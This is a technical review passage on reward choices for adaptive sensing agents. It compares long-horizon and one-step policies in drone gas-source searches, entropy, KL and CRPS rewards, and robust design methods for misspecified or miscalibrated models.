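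Shen and Huan constructed a case in which the first measurement is useless. A vehicle in the middle of a square takes two measurements to locate a source that starts releasing a contaminant only after the first one. Moving carries a small penalty. The contaminant spreads equally in all directions, so a reading indicates the source's approximate distance but not its direction. Readings from a corner are the most informative on average because only a quarter of the circle around a corner lies inside the square, which leaves fewer places where the source could be.

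The vehicle can cover only half the distance to a corner in one move. The one-step policy stays in the middle for the first measurement, since moving is penalized and brings no immediate gain, and is then too far away to reach a corner. The long-horizon policy moves at once despite the penalty and gets much closer.

Shen and Huan also tested two cases with a wind that strengthens towards the top right, and included a fixed plan that looks ahead but cannot react to readings. The table gives average rewards over 10,000 episodes, in nats after subtracting any movement costs:

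| Case | Long-horizon policy | One-step policy | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source inactive at first, two measurements | 0.615 | 0.552 | – |
| Strengthening wind, two measurements | 1.344 | 1.178 | 1.264 |
| Strengthening wind, four measurements, source strength and width also unknown | 3.435 | 3.057 | 2.856 |

When there is wind and the agent takes two measurements, the one-step policy sends it to the lower left, where the first reading is most informative. This leaves the agent in the wrong place when the plume has blown to the upper right. The fixed plan avoids this mistake. With four measurements, reacting to the readings matters more than looking ahead, so the one-step policy beats the fixed plan.

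In other problems, an agent has to disturb an object before measuring it. *TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates the mass and length of a pendulum by twisting it at the pivot. While the pendulum hangs straight down, its response depends only on its mass times the square of its length, so no twist can separate the two. The agent first has to swing the pendulum away from the vertical, which takes several steps because the twisting force is limited. Another agent pushes a cart with a pole attached. The first push reveals the mass of the cart and the length of the pole, but the agent can't learn anything about the mass of the pole until the pole has tilted.

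An agent that plans ahead also needs to know how many steps it has left, because a preparatory step is worthless if no measurement follows. Kerrigan and colleagues tested this by training policies to locate two sources with 30 measurements. When the policy received the current step number as an input, the method of Rossa and colleagues gained at least 18.6 nats of information, compared with 9.4 without it. A reinforcement learning method with a reward at every step gained about 12 nats with or without the step number. Kerrigan and colleagues suggest that this method may already have learned which choices suit which step from its stepwise rewards and its learned estimates of future reward.

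### Infotaxis and long-horizon learning

The best-known one-step strategy for finding a source is infotaxis, in which the agent always makes the move with the highest expected information gain. Reaching the source would remove all uncertainty about its position, so infotaxis gives some weight to going where the source probably is. However, *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (2022) notes that the chance of finding the source on the next step is usually small, so the agent mostly explores and is often too cautious.

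In *Searching for a source without gradients*, Loisy and Eloy (2021) used deep reinforcement learning to look for nearly optimal search policies. These policies reduced the average search time by 20–50% in one dimension and 5–15% in two, compared with infotaxis. The difference overstates how much is lost by looking only one step ahead, because infotaxis is designed to gain information, while the learned policies were trained to find the source quickly. Infotaxis performed almost as well as the learned policies when Loisy and Eloy added an estimate of the distance to the source.

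In *Guiding drones by information gain*, Van Hove and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same measure of information. Their simulated drone starts in the centre of an 11 by 11 grid and makes 20 moves. The gas source can be in any cell and have one of five emission rates. The wind is known, and the sensor counts gas particles, with random variation. One drone uses infotaxis. The other uses a neural network that estimates future rewards. The network was trained over 20,000 episodes with an undiscounted level reward of −H after every step. Before training, its estimates are close to zero, so this drone at first behaves almost like infotaxis.

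In 5,000 test episodes, the trained drone succeeded 71% of the time and infotaxis 58%, where success required a final belief of at least 50% in the right combination. The trained drone did better at every emission rate:

| Emission rate (relative units) | Reinforcement learning | Infotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 65% | 49% |
| 3 | 80% | 65% |
| 4 | 84% | 72% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% |

When neither drone detects any gas, both move downwind. The trained drone sweeps from side to side near the middle, so it can still turn toward either side. The infotaxis drone follows the edge of the grid, which can take it close to the source or far from it. Infotaxis did better for 24% of source positions, mostly those in the corner it tends to head for.

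The level reward favours narrowing the belief early, but success depends only on the final belief. Van Hove and colleagues did not train a drone on terminal or incremental rewards, so the 71% may understate what planning ahead can achieve.

The advantage also depends on the conditions. Without wind, the two drones performed about equally well, possibly because a symmetrical plume gives little information about direction. Loisy and Heinonen (2023) tested four search problems in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* and found that deep reinforcement learning did worse than infotaxis in a windy one where the agent detects almost nothing. Other long-horizon planning methods also beat deep reinforcement learning there, which suggests that training failed to find a good policy, not that planning ahead was useless.

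## The drone experiment that compared the rewards directly

In 2023, van Hove and colleagues tested whether an agent's reward has to use the true value, θ*. They trained simulated drones to measure a source of carbon dioxide, rewarding one with the negative CRPS, which uses θ*, and the other two with KL divergence and negative entropy, which do not. The task, belief update and learning algorithm were the same for all three. The two drones trained without θ* in their rewards estimated the source about as well as the one trained with it. But the task was simple, and several of its features make the three rewards similar.

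### The simulated flights

The drone estimates a flux, the mass of carbon dioxide that a patch of ground emits per square metre per second. All fluxes and CRPS values below are in milligrams per square metre per second. The wind and the position of the source are known, so the flux is the only unknown.

The drone flies over a square kilometre divided into a 10 by 10 grid of 100-metre cells. The source is near one corner, and a wind of 4 metres per second carries the gas diagonally across the area. A Gaussian plume model predicts the gas concentration in each cell. It assumes that the plume does not change over time and that its concentration follows a bell curve both vertically and across the wind. The background concentration is 400 parts per million (ppm).

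A flight lasts 32 minutes and yields 16 readings, each the average of 12 sensor measurements taken over two minutes. After each reading, the drone moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. The error of a reading has a standard deviation of 30/√12, or 8.7 ppm.

The prior on the flux is lognormal, meaning the logarithm of the flux has a normal distribution, which keeps the flux positive. The prior has a median of 100 and a peak at 30. For each training flight, the simulator picks a true flux between 200 and 300, the range of a strong source such as an industrial plant.

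An ensemble Kalman filter represents the belief as 100 candidate fluxes. To update the belief, it predicts the reading for each candidate, compares the prediction with the actual reading, and then shifts the candidates in four iterations towards values that fit better.

The drones learn by tabular Q-learning. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every combination of a state s and a move a. The entry estimates the total reward that the drone will collect from that point on. A state consists of the drone's position and the time step. After each move, the algorithm corrects the entry:

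Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ is the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one, and each update moves the old estimate a tenth of the way to the new one. Training took 1.5 million flights, each starting from a random cell on the edge of the grid. The table has fewer than 8,000 entries, so the algorithm updated each one about 3,000 times on average. The drone chose all its moves at random at first, and only 1% of them by the end.

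### The three rewards

The drone receives a reward after every reading. With bₜ for the belief after t readings and b₀ for the prior, the three rewards are:

- Negative CRPS: −CRPS(bₜ, θ*)
- KL divergence: KL(bₜ ‖ b₀)
- Negative entropy: −H(bₜ)

The KL divergence is always measured from the prior at the start of the flight to the current belief. All three are therefore level rewards, and they are summed without discounting over the 16 readings. Shen and Huan's theorem on stepwise and terminal KL rewards does not apply because it concerns divergences between successive beliefs.

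Van Hove and colleagues see the two label-free rewards as differing in their reference distribution, which is the prior for KL divergence and a uniform distribution for entropy.

These rewards can disagree sharply about individual beliefs. Suppose the true flux is 250 and compare three lognormal beliefs, each with an uncertainty of about 10%:

| Median of the belief | Negative CRPS | KL divergence from the prior (nats) | Negative entropy (nats) |
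|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −143.8 | 1.90 | −3.72 |
| 250 | −5.8 | 2.25 | −4.64 |
| 400 | −129.3 | 2.70 | −5.11 |

The CRPS reward is highest for the correct belief. The KL reward is highest for the belief at 400, because that belief is farthest from the prior's median of 100. The entropy reward is highest for the belief at 100, because 10% of a small flux is a narrower range than 10% of a large one.

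The drone can choose only where to take readings, and good readings move its belief towards the true flux whatever the reward is. If it could choose its final belief directly, the three rewards would train it to behave in three different ways.

### How the drones flew and how well they did

Every trained drone took a shortest path to the cell with the highest concentration. The drone trained on entropy then stayed there for the rest of the flight. When the drones started upwind or to the side of the source, the one trained on CRPS took one reading in a neighbouring cell, and the one trained on KL divergence took three. Drones that started downwind flew up through the plume and had time for only two readings in the most concentrated cell.

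To compare the results, van Hove and colleagues calculated the CRPS of the final belief for a true flux of 250. They also tested an untrained drone that followed a preplanned grid path across the plume. The table gives the average CRPS and its standard deviation over 5,000 flights; a lower CRPS is better.

| Reward | Upwind start | Downwind start | Crosswind start | Preplanned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
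| Negative CRPS | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 5.5 ± 4.0 | 2.7 ± 1.9 | – |
| KL divergence | 2.1 ± 1.5 | 5.6 ± 4.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 | – |
| Negative entropy | 1.9 ± 1.4 | 5.5 ± 3.9 | 2.5 ± 1.8 | – |
| None (grid path) | – | – | – | 20.3 ± 13.4 |

The prior has a CRPS of about 84 when the true flux is 250. The grid path removes three quarters of that error, and the trained drones remove more than 93% of it. The choice of reward affects the error much less than the choice between a trained path and the grid path, and also less than the starting point. A drone that starts downwind ends with more than twice the error of one that starts upwind, whichever reward it was trained with.

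### Why the three rewards led to the same cell

The physics of the task explains most of the agreement. In a Gaussian plume, the concentration above background is proportional to the flux. Let kᵢ be the rise in concentration, at the place of reading i, for each additional unit of flux. It is large in the middle of the plume and almost zero outside it. If the readings have normal errors with standard deviation σ, and they soon outweigh the prior, the standard deviation s of the belief after n readings is approximately

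s ≈ σ / √(k₁² + k₂² + … + kₙ²)

The formula includes where the drone took its readings but not the readings themselves. To minimise s, the drone should take as many readings as it can in the most concentrated cell, where k is largest. Van Hove and colleagues give a similar explanation for the behaviour, that a reading there is more informative because the sensor's error is smaller relative to the signal.

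All three rewards improve as s falls, including the KL divergence from the prior for a given true flux. When there is a single unknown and the belief is narrow and centred near the truth, the three rewards rank beliefs in nearly the same way.

The results fit this explanation. A drone that took all 16 readings in the best cell would have eight times as many readings there as one that arrived in time for two, so its error should be smaller by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. For the entropy reward, the downwind error is 2.9 times the upwind error.

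Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin (2026) describe the same convergence more generally in *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits*. With many measurements, a belief usually concentrates into a narrow, nearly normal distribution, and gaining information then also reduces squared error. When measurements are few and the belief keeps an irregular shape, they recommend rewarding low squared error directly if the user will judge the result by it.

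### Did entropy really beat the CRPS?

The drone trained on negative entropy had a slightly lower average CRPS than the drone trained on the CRPS, by 0.1 from the upwind start and 0.2 from the crosswind start. Single flights varied much more than this, with standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9, but an average over 5,000 flights is far more precise. For the crosswind start, the standard error of the average is 1.9/√5,000, or 0.03, for the CRPS drone and about the same for the entropy drone. The gap of 0.2 is about five times the standard error of the difference, so sensor noise in the test flights is an unlikely cause. Such noise is even less likely to explain the KL drone's crosswind average of 3.1, which is 24% above the entropy drone's.

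The variation between flights is also close to what sensor noise should produce. For a correct normal belief of fixed width, the standard deviation of the CRPS is 0.71 times its average. For the trained drones, this ratio is between 0.70 and 0.74.

The 5,000 flights test only one trained table for each reward. The starting cells, true fluxes, sensor errors and exploratory moves in Q-learning are all random, so a second training run with the same reward could produce a slightly different path. Van Hove and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the gaps show that one particular path is better than another but do not establish that entropy is generally the better reward.

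One reason a drone trained on the CRPS might not achieve the lowest final CRPS is that training rewarded accuracy at every step, whereas the table gives only the score of the final belief.

The other is that the entropy reward varies less by chance, which makes small differences between paths easier to learn. After ten readings in the best cell, an eleventh narrows the belief by only about 5%. The CRPS reward fluctuates by about 70% of its average from flight to flight, which can hide such a gain. The KL reward varies with the true flux. On the same path, with a belief 10 units wide, it is 2.79 nats if the flux is 200 and 3.50 if it is 300, while the entropy reward is −3.72 nats in both cases. Because the algorithm always gives the newest flight a weight of one tenth, these fluctuations never average out completely.

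This could explain why only the entropy drone learned to stay put. It does not explain why the KL drone strayed more often than the CRPS drone, and van Hove and colleagues did not test this explanation. They conclude only that the choice between KL divergence and entropy had a minor effect on the final estimate.

### A policy that cannot see its belief

The policy receives the drone's position and the time step as inputs, but not the drone's belief. Two drones in the same cell at the same time therefore make the same move, even if one is almost certain of the flux and the other knows very little. Since the moves have no random element, the starting cell determines a trained drone's entire path. The experiment thus compares optimised fixed paths with an unoptimised one. It does not test whether a reward can teach a drone to react to what it measures.

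Keshvari and colleagues set out what such a restriction can cost:

best fixed schedule ≤ best adaptive policy ≤ average result of an agent that knows θ*

An adaptive policy can always ignore its readings and follow the fixed schedule, so it cannot do worse than that schedule. It also cannot do better than an imaginary agent that knows the true value and picks the ideal schedule for it. In the carbon dioxide task, the most concentrated cell is the same for every flux, so that agent would fly almost the same path whatever the flux. The fixed schedule, the adaptive policy and the imaginary agent therefore perform nearly equally well, and the drone loses little by not seeing its belief.

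If the position of the source were unknown, the best path would depend on the readings, and the restriction would hurt performance. The choice of reward would also matter more, because the policy could respond differently to a narrow belief and a correct one.

Leaving the belief out of the state also violates Q-learning's assumption that the state contains everything that affects future rewards. The reward after the next reading depends partly on the readings the drone has already taken. A drone that reached a cell through the plume has a narrower belief than one that flew around the plume, but both use the same table entry. The algorithm averages over the two histories, so it might not find the best path even with unlimited training.

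### Truths that the prior considered unlikely

Only about a tenth of the prior's probability lies in the range of the true fluxes, with 74% below it and 16% above, so truth-based and label-free averages can differ. For example, the prior implies an expected CRPS of about 103, but its actual CRPS is about 84 when the true flux is 250.

This mismatch had little effect on the final estimates, because informative readings quickly outweighed the prior. But it favoured the KL reward, since moving away from the prior's median almost always meant moving towards the truth. If the true fluxes had been drawn from the whole prior, many would have been close to 100. The belief would then not have moved as far, so the KL reward would have been lower for the same precision.

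Low fluxes would also have been a harder test, because the sensor's error does not shrink with the flux. A drone that can measure a flux of 250 to within 4% would measure a flux of 30 only to within about 33%. The prior would then influence the belief more, and the approximation that makes all three rewards depend only on s would be less accurate.

The simulated sensor is simpler than a real one. Van Hove and colleagues cite a typical error of 30 ppm plus 3% of the reading, but simulate only the 30 ppm. The omitted 3% would be at least 12 ppm at background concentration and would grow inside the plume, which would reduce the advantage of the most concentrated cell. Dividing the error by √12 also assumes that the 12 measurements have independent errors. A sensor that always reads 10 ppm too high would keep that error however long the drone hovered. Such a bias would lower the CRPS reward,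 but the entropy reward would still rise as the belief narrowed.

### The reward that disappeared from the abstract

Van Hove and colleagues published the study as a conference article, which exists in two versions. In the abstract of the earlier version, dated 13 August 2023, they reported that a reward based on gas concentration moved the belief furthest towards the true flux. They wrote only that KL divergence showed "potential" for more complex tasks, such as several sources at unknown positions. The abstract of the final version, dated two days later, does not mention a concentration reward. In it, they concluded that information-based rewards "can match the performance of an error-based reward function". Neither abstract gives a reason for the change.

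The earlier finding fits the final results, because all the trained drones headed for the cell with the highest gas concentration, and a reward for high readings would send a drone there directly. In this task, a designer could have obtained nearly the same flight without calculating a belief during training. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the drones learned to seek information or to seek gas.

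*CIG-RL* compares learned methods for a drone searching for a source at an unknown position, using noisy readings. The researchers retrained every method under the same noise and counted a search as successful if the final estimate was within a metre of the source. AID-RL, which partly pursues high concentrations, succeeded in 73.9% of searches, and in 63.4% when the noise was stronger. GMM IG-RL, which rewards information gain, succeeded in 91.6%, and in 86.0% under the stronger noise. The researchers attribute AID-RL's lower success rates to spurious high readings, although the two methods differ in more than their rewards.

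### How far "can match" reaches

The 2023 experiment supports the claim that a designer can leave θ* out of the reward with little or no loss in performance when only one quantity is unknown, the measurement model is correct and a few good readings outweigh the prior. Under those conditions, the same flight both narrows the belief and makes it accurate. The experiment provides much less evidence about tasks in which a drone can narrow its belief by flying to one place and correct it by flying to another.

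Later comparisons of rewards for gas searches have not filled this gap. *Enhanced Reward Function Design for Source Term Estimation* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed rewards based on penalties, distance, concentration and entropy. It then proposed summarising the belief as a mixture of bell curves and rewarding a reduction in its variance or a gain in information. In simulations, the new rewards outperformed the existing ones and were particularly robust to noise. These results suggest that the choice of label-free reward matters, but they do not show how any of these rewards compares with the CRPS.

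The method proposed in *CIG-RL* had the highest success rates in that study, at 98.3% and 95.0%, but its reward depends partly on the true source position. At each step, the reward combines expected information gain with a penalty for distance from the estimated source, and the penalty grows as the belief narrows. It also includes a bonus for changes in belief that a neural network fails to predict. Finally, the agent earns 10 points for finding the source, which in training means ending with an estimate within 3 metres of the true position. Removing either the bonus or the stepwise information reward made the method do worse. *CIG-RL* does not report a version without the 10 points, so it is unknown how much they contribute.

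Van Hove and colleagues moved on to unknown source positions and policies with access to the belief, but they did not train a drone on the CRPS for comparison in either 2024 or 2026.

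## When the agent's model is wrong: confidence without accuracy

A label-free reward has the same average as its truth-based counterpart only if the agent's beliefs are calibrated. A wrong sensor model, a bad prior or a poor approximation of Bayes' rule can make them miscalibrated. The agent can then earn a high reward for a confident but wrong belief.

### The term that a label-free reward leaves out

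Collect all the episodes in which the agent ends with the same belief p, and let q be the distribution of the true values across those episodes. If the agent's model is exact, q is the same as p. Whatever the model, the average log score in this group is

average of ln p(θ*) = −H(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

H(q) is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows exactly how often each true value occurs after such readings. The KL divergence is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only if the agent's probabilities match those frequencies. The label-free reward for the same belief is −H(p), which does not depend on q.

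For example, a drone might end many flights 95% sure that a leak is large, when only 60% of those leaks are large. The table compares this drone with one that reports 60%. All values are in nats.

| Stated chance of a large leak | Label-free reward, −H(p) | Remaining uncertainty, −H(q) | Cost of miscalibration, −KL(q ‖ p) | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.67 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
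| 95% | −0.20 | −0.67 | −0.56 | −1.23 |

The overconfident drone earns the higher label-free reward, but its log score is worse than the −0.69 it would get for always stating 50%. Every proper score splits the same way, into the generalised entropy of q and a divergence between q and p. If the two possible leaks are 1 and 4 kilograms per hour, the overconfident drone's beliefs imply a CRPS of 0.14, but it gets 1.09.

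### Two sensors

Suppose an agent is looking for a leak along a pipe. Its prior for the leak's position is normal with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and it can take one reading from one of two sensors. The agent correctly believes that the first sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 5 metres. It believes that the second sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1 metre, but damage has raised it to 15 metres.

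| Reading | Standard deviation of the belief (m) | Entropy reduction (nats) | Expected CRPS (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 5.64 |
| Honest sensor | 4.47 | 0.80 | 2.52 |
| Damaged sensor, agent assumes noise of 1 m | 1.00 | 2.31 | 11.3 |
| Damaged sensor, agent knows the noise is 15 m | 8.32 | 0.18 | 4.69 |

An agent rewarded for entropy reduction picks the damaged sensor and ends up with twice the expected error of its prior. The last row shows that the increase comes from the wrong noise figure, since the same sensor would be slightly useful to an agent that knew its real noise.

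KL divergence makes the damaged sensor look even better. The agent expects 2.31 nats from it but receives 3.41 on average, because the noisy readings move the belief further than the agent's model predicts.

A sensor can be the better choice even when the agent is overconfident in it. If the damaged sensor's real noise were below about 3.8 metres, that sensor would still give a lower expected CRPS than the correctly modelled one, even though the agent would be far too sure of the result.

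A truth-based reward helps only if the training simulator reproduces the sensor's fault. If the simulator produces readings with 15 metres of noise while the agent's update assumes 1 metre, an agent trained on the CRPS learns to avoid the damaged sensor. If the simulator also uses 1 metre of noise, the CRPS in training averages 0.56 metres, and the agent picks the damaged sensor, as the entropy agent does.

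If the agent's model is correct, a free reading never hurts on average, and adding noise to a sensor never improves it. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that these rules fail when the model or the inference is wrong, and that the designs ranked as most informative can become harmful. The damaged sensor is an example. If someone adds random noise of 15 metres to its reading and tells the agent, the reading gets worse, but the agent trusts it less. The expected CRPS falls from 11.3 to 5.39 metres, slightly better than the prior.

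### Why maximising information finds the faults

An agent that could choose among hundreds of sensors would be especially likely to pick one whose noise it underestimates, because such sensors look the most informative. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026), in *DiffBED*, derive this tendency by splitting the expected information gain into three parts:

expected gain = real gain + overconfidence + [H(readings the model predicts) − H(real readings)]

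The real gain is what an agent with the correct measurement model would expect. The overconfidence term is the entropy of real readings for a known θ minus the entropy that the agent's model gives them, averaged over θ. For the damaged sensor, the sum is 0.18 + 2.71 − 0.58 = 2.31 nats, so less than a tenth of the gain the agent expects is real.

The last term offsets some of the overconfidence, but Saravanan and colleagues argue that it usually offsets too little. Before a measurement, uncertainty about θ already spreads out the predicted readings, so their total spread can look plausible even if the model predicts far too narrow a range of readings for each θ. Saravanan and colleagues compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores highly by exploiting a flaw in its reward.

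In one experiment, agents searched for hidden sources using a model that was accurate inside eight circles. Outside them, the real signals were weaker than the model predicted. An agent that maximised expected information gain often measured outside the circles, and it located the sources less accurately than an agent that chose its measurements at random from a distribution centred on the circles. Its error was larger when it picked the position with the highest expected information gain from 1,000 candidates than when it picked from five.

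Another test simulated an eyewitness trying to identify a face. In each round, the program showed the witness four images, and the witness ranked the two most similar to the suspect. The measurement model used a neural network to compute similarity. When the program could change every pixel to maximise information gain, it produced images that looked like random noise. The model confidently predicted how a witness would rank these images, although no person could rank them reliably. After 50 rounds, the program's belief had concentrated on a wrong face.

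The DiffBED method adds a reward for realistic images:

α × expected information gain + ln p_ref(image)

Here p_ref is the probability of the image under a generative model trained on real pictures, and α sets the balance between the two goals. The method samples images that score well on this sum instead of searching for the highest-scoring one. Its expected gain was lower than that of direct maximisation, but it recovered the face better than any other method tested. In a similar search for a customer's ideal shoe, choosing the most informative of 1,000 real photographs worked slightly better than this method.

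The remedy requires the designer to know roughly where the measurement model is reliable. In the source search, the designers centred the reference distribution on the eight circles where the model was right, but a designer in the field might not know where the model is right.

### What happened to the methane drones

Van Hove and colleagues trained their methane drone on entropy reduction but judged it mainly by the CRPS. They simulated 25,000 flights for each strategy to compare one-step and long-horizon drones with a preplanned one that sweeps the area in parallel lines.

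| Strategy | Steps | Median entropy reduction (nats) | Emission rate estimated worse than by the prior | Source position estimated worse than by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preplanned | 108 | 2.2 | 36% | 10% |
| One-step | 108 | 5.5 | 34% | 9% |
| One-step | 27 | 0.3 | 48% | 33% |
| Long-horizon | 108 | 8.9 | 24% | 4% |
| Long-horizon | 27 | 7.5 | 38% | 11% |

The 108-step long-horizon flights had the highest information gain and the lowest median CRPS, at 0.6 kilograms per hour for the emission rate and 10 metres for the position. Rewarding information therefore improved accuracy overall.

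However, an agent can gain more information without achieving a better CRPS. Van Hove and colleagues combined the CRPS for position and emission rate by dividing each by that of the prior and averaging the two ratios, so a value above 1 is worse than the prior. The 27-step long-horizon drone scored 0.64 on this normalised CRPS and the 108-step one-step drone scored 0.62, although the long-horizon drone had gained 2 nats more. Part of this discrepancy may come from the wind, which counts towards the entropy but not towards the normalised CRPS.

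The best drone's estimate of the emission rate was worse than the prior's on 24% of its flights. Only 2% of its flights gained less than 1 nat of information, so on at least 22% the drone became noticeably more certain overall while its estimate of the emission rate got worse. The drone was not necessarily overconfident on these flights, because an unlucky reading can worsen the CRPS even when its model is exact.

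A comparison with two drones gives stronger evidence. The drones shared one belief and each took a reading at every step. The program either updated the belief with one reading and then the other, or with both at once. Under exact Bayes' rule the two procedures give the same posterior, but with the particle filter they did not:

| Update | Information gain (nats) | Normalised CRPS (lower is better) |
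|---|---|---|
| One reading at a time | 7.4 | 0.46 |
| Both readings at once | 9.2 | 0.55 |

Updating with both readings at once earned more reward but gave worse estimates than updating with one at a time. The policy for one-at-a-time updates had also been trained for longer, starting from the joint-update policy. But van Hove and colleagues found a worse CRPS with joint updates in every two-drone configuration they tested, so the extra training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

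One suggested explanation is that joint updates made the belief too narrow and possibly centred it on wrong values. Suppose each reading leaves only a tenth of the filter's 1,000 candidates with much weight. Two readings at once leave about ten candidates, and the filter has to rebuild the whole belief from those. If it updates after each reading, it keeps about 100 candidates and spreads copies of them to nearby values before applying the next reading. The belief then stays wider and is less likely to lose the values near the truth.

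The noise and the physics make such a loss more harmful. A strong source far away can produce nearly the same readings as a weak one nearby, so the filter needs to keep both possibilities until a reading separates them. Van Hove and colleagues chose one pair of flights to show the effect of noise. Two independent drones gained 3.6 nats and had a CRPS of 0.3 kilograms per hour for the emission rate, while two cooperating drones gained 9.8 nats but had a CRPS of 0.9. The cooperating drones located the source precisely but overestimated the leak because several of their readings in the plume were too high.

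All this happened with a correct measurement model, but outdoors the model can be wrong too. For instance, the simulated readings have independent errors, while real gusts affect several readings in a row. If 16 readings all contain the same error, they give no more information than one, but an agent that treats the errors as independent reports a standard deviation four times too small. Van Hove and colleagues cite studies in which ignoring such correlations made source searches less accurate, and in which modelling them, or combining several measurement models, helped.

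### When early evidence is misleading

An agent with a correct model can still be misled at first if its early readings happen to favour a false hypothesis. Kulick and colleagues argue that minimising expected entropy can then make the mistake persist. In their example, an agent has to decide whether a smooth or a more flexible model generated a curve. After two readings, it is about 90% sure of the flexible model, but the smooth one is correct. To minimise expected entropy, it would next measure very close to the points it has already measured, where it would learn little.

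They explain that evidence for the truth has to make the agent less certain before it can make it more certain. As the probability of the false hypothesis falls from 90%, the entropy rises at first, and it does not drop below its starting level until the probability of the true hypothesis passes 90%. They propose a method called MaxCE (maximum cross-entropy), which chooses the measurement with the highest expected reversed divergence, KL(bₜ ‖ bₜ₊₁). This rewards changes in either direction.

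| Probability of the false hypothesis after the reading (90% before) | Entropy reduction (nats) | Reversed KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 60% | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.76 |

This explanation is incomplete because the ordinary KL divergence also rewards all three changes, yet maximising its expected value leads to the same choices as minimising expected entropy. The reversed criterion also averages over the readings the agent expects, and a misled agent expects readings that fit its false belief.

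The reversed criterion can even prefer the less useful measurement. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a leak is large, but it is small. It can use one of two alarms:

| Chance of alarm if the leak is large | Chance of alarm if the leak is small | Expected entropy reduction (nats) | Expected reversed KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Using entropy, the agent would choose the alarm in the top row. Since the leak is small, this alarm has a 50% chance of sounding. If it sounds, the agent's probability of a small leak rises from 10% to 85%. Using the reversed criterion, the agent would choose the other alarm, which will almost certainly stay silent and leave the agent 82% sure that the leak is large. The support for reversing the divergence therefore comes mainly from experiments.

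In the clearest example, a simulated robot explores furniture to find out which parts lock others, such as a key that locks a drawer. Its prior gives each part a 70% chance of moving independently. Kulick and colleagues ran each strategy 50 times. The robot that minimised expected entropy identified only the independent parts, which the prior already favoured. A robot that acted at random slowly discovered some of the locks, but its entropy rose because it was giving up a confident prior. Judged by entropy alone, the random robot would look worse than the one that had found no locks. MaxCE raised the entropy slightly at first, but after three observations it had the lowest entropy of the three strategies. A real robot using MaxCE worked out within a few interactions that a key locked an office drawer.

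In another experiment, the agent had to find out which of three inputs a function depended on. MaxCE reduced the entropy of the agent's belief fastest, averaged over 100 runs. But both MaxCE and the entropy method predicted the function's values poorly, because they chose points that separate the hypotheses instead of points that matter for prediction. The best predictions came from mixing MaxCE with a rule that measures wherever predictions are most uncertain.

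The advantage disappeared when none of the hypotheses was true. The task was to estimate the position of an X-ray slice in the body from 384 measurements, and all three candidate models were approximations. Neither MaxCE nor the entropy method reduced the entropy quickly or noticeably improved its predictions. Kulick and colleagues suggest that both methods kept challenging a belief that could not converge on a true hypothesis, because there was none. A language model that asks questions to narrow down a list of possible answers faces the same difficulty if the right answer is not on the list.

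### Designing for a model that may be wrong

Rewarding an agent for good decisions instead of information can still leave it confident but wrong if it calculates the expected decision loss from its own belief. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports that such methods can quickly reach confident but fragile decisions. It proposes choosing data that keep the decision stable under plausible worst-case changes in conditions.

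Another idea is to calculate the information gain under the process that generates the readings. Callahan and Catanach defend a measure of this kind, the expected generalised information gain, because it penalises errors in the agent's inference. Because nobody knows the real process, the designer has to specify a family of models that contains it and check how the measure varies across the family.

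#### Measuring where the answer will be used

An agent uses its model both to choose data and to interpret them, so a wrong model can cause errors at both steps. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) studies how this affects predictions.

Suppose the true curve is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, but the agent assumes a straight line. The most informative places to measure a straight line are its two ends. Both readings are close to 1, so the agent concludes that y is about 1 everywhere. The best straight line is y = 1/3. Its mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.53 for the agent's line. Further readings at the ends make the agent more certain of its line without making the line more accurate.

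Tang and colleagues divide the prediction error into three parts:

- misspecification bias, the error of the best predictor that the model allows
- estimation bias, the squared distance between that predictor and the one the agent learned
- error amplification, which is positive if the two errors tend to point the same way and negative if they tend to cancel

In the straight-line example, the first two parts are 0.09 and 0.44, and the third is zero. In nonlinear models, the third part can matter. If the best predictor is 2 units too high at some point, the agent's squared error there is 1 when its predictor is 1 unit below the best one, and 9 when it is 1 unit above.

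The paper's method, R-IDeA, looks for measurements that are informative, resemble the cases the agent will later have to predict, and push the predictor against the model's bias. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed methods that pursued informativeness, resemblance, or both. It still updates the belief with ordinary Bayes' rule, so the agent can remain overconfident about the data it has chosen.

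#### Trusting the readings less

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, change both the choice of measurements and the update. They imagine a game in which an opponent alters the real process to make the experiment as uninformative as possible, but can move it only a limited KL divergence away from the agent's model. The best response is to weaken the effect of each reading:

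new belief ∝ old belief × p(y | θ, a)^α

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how much the designer trusts the model. At α = 1, the update is Bayes' rule. For normal noise, lowering α affects the belief in the same way as assuming a noisier sensor. For example, α = 0.25 is equivalent to doubling the assumed standard deviation.

The expected information gain changes too. If the prior and the noise are normal, with variances v and s², it becomes

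½ ln(1 + αv/s²)

Other distributions usually have no such formula, but when α is close to 1, the new measure is roughly the ordinary expected gain minus a penalty for gains that vary a lot.

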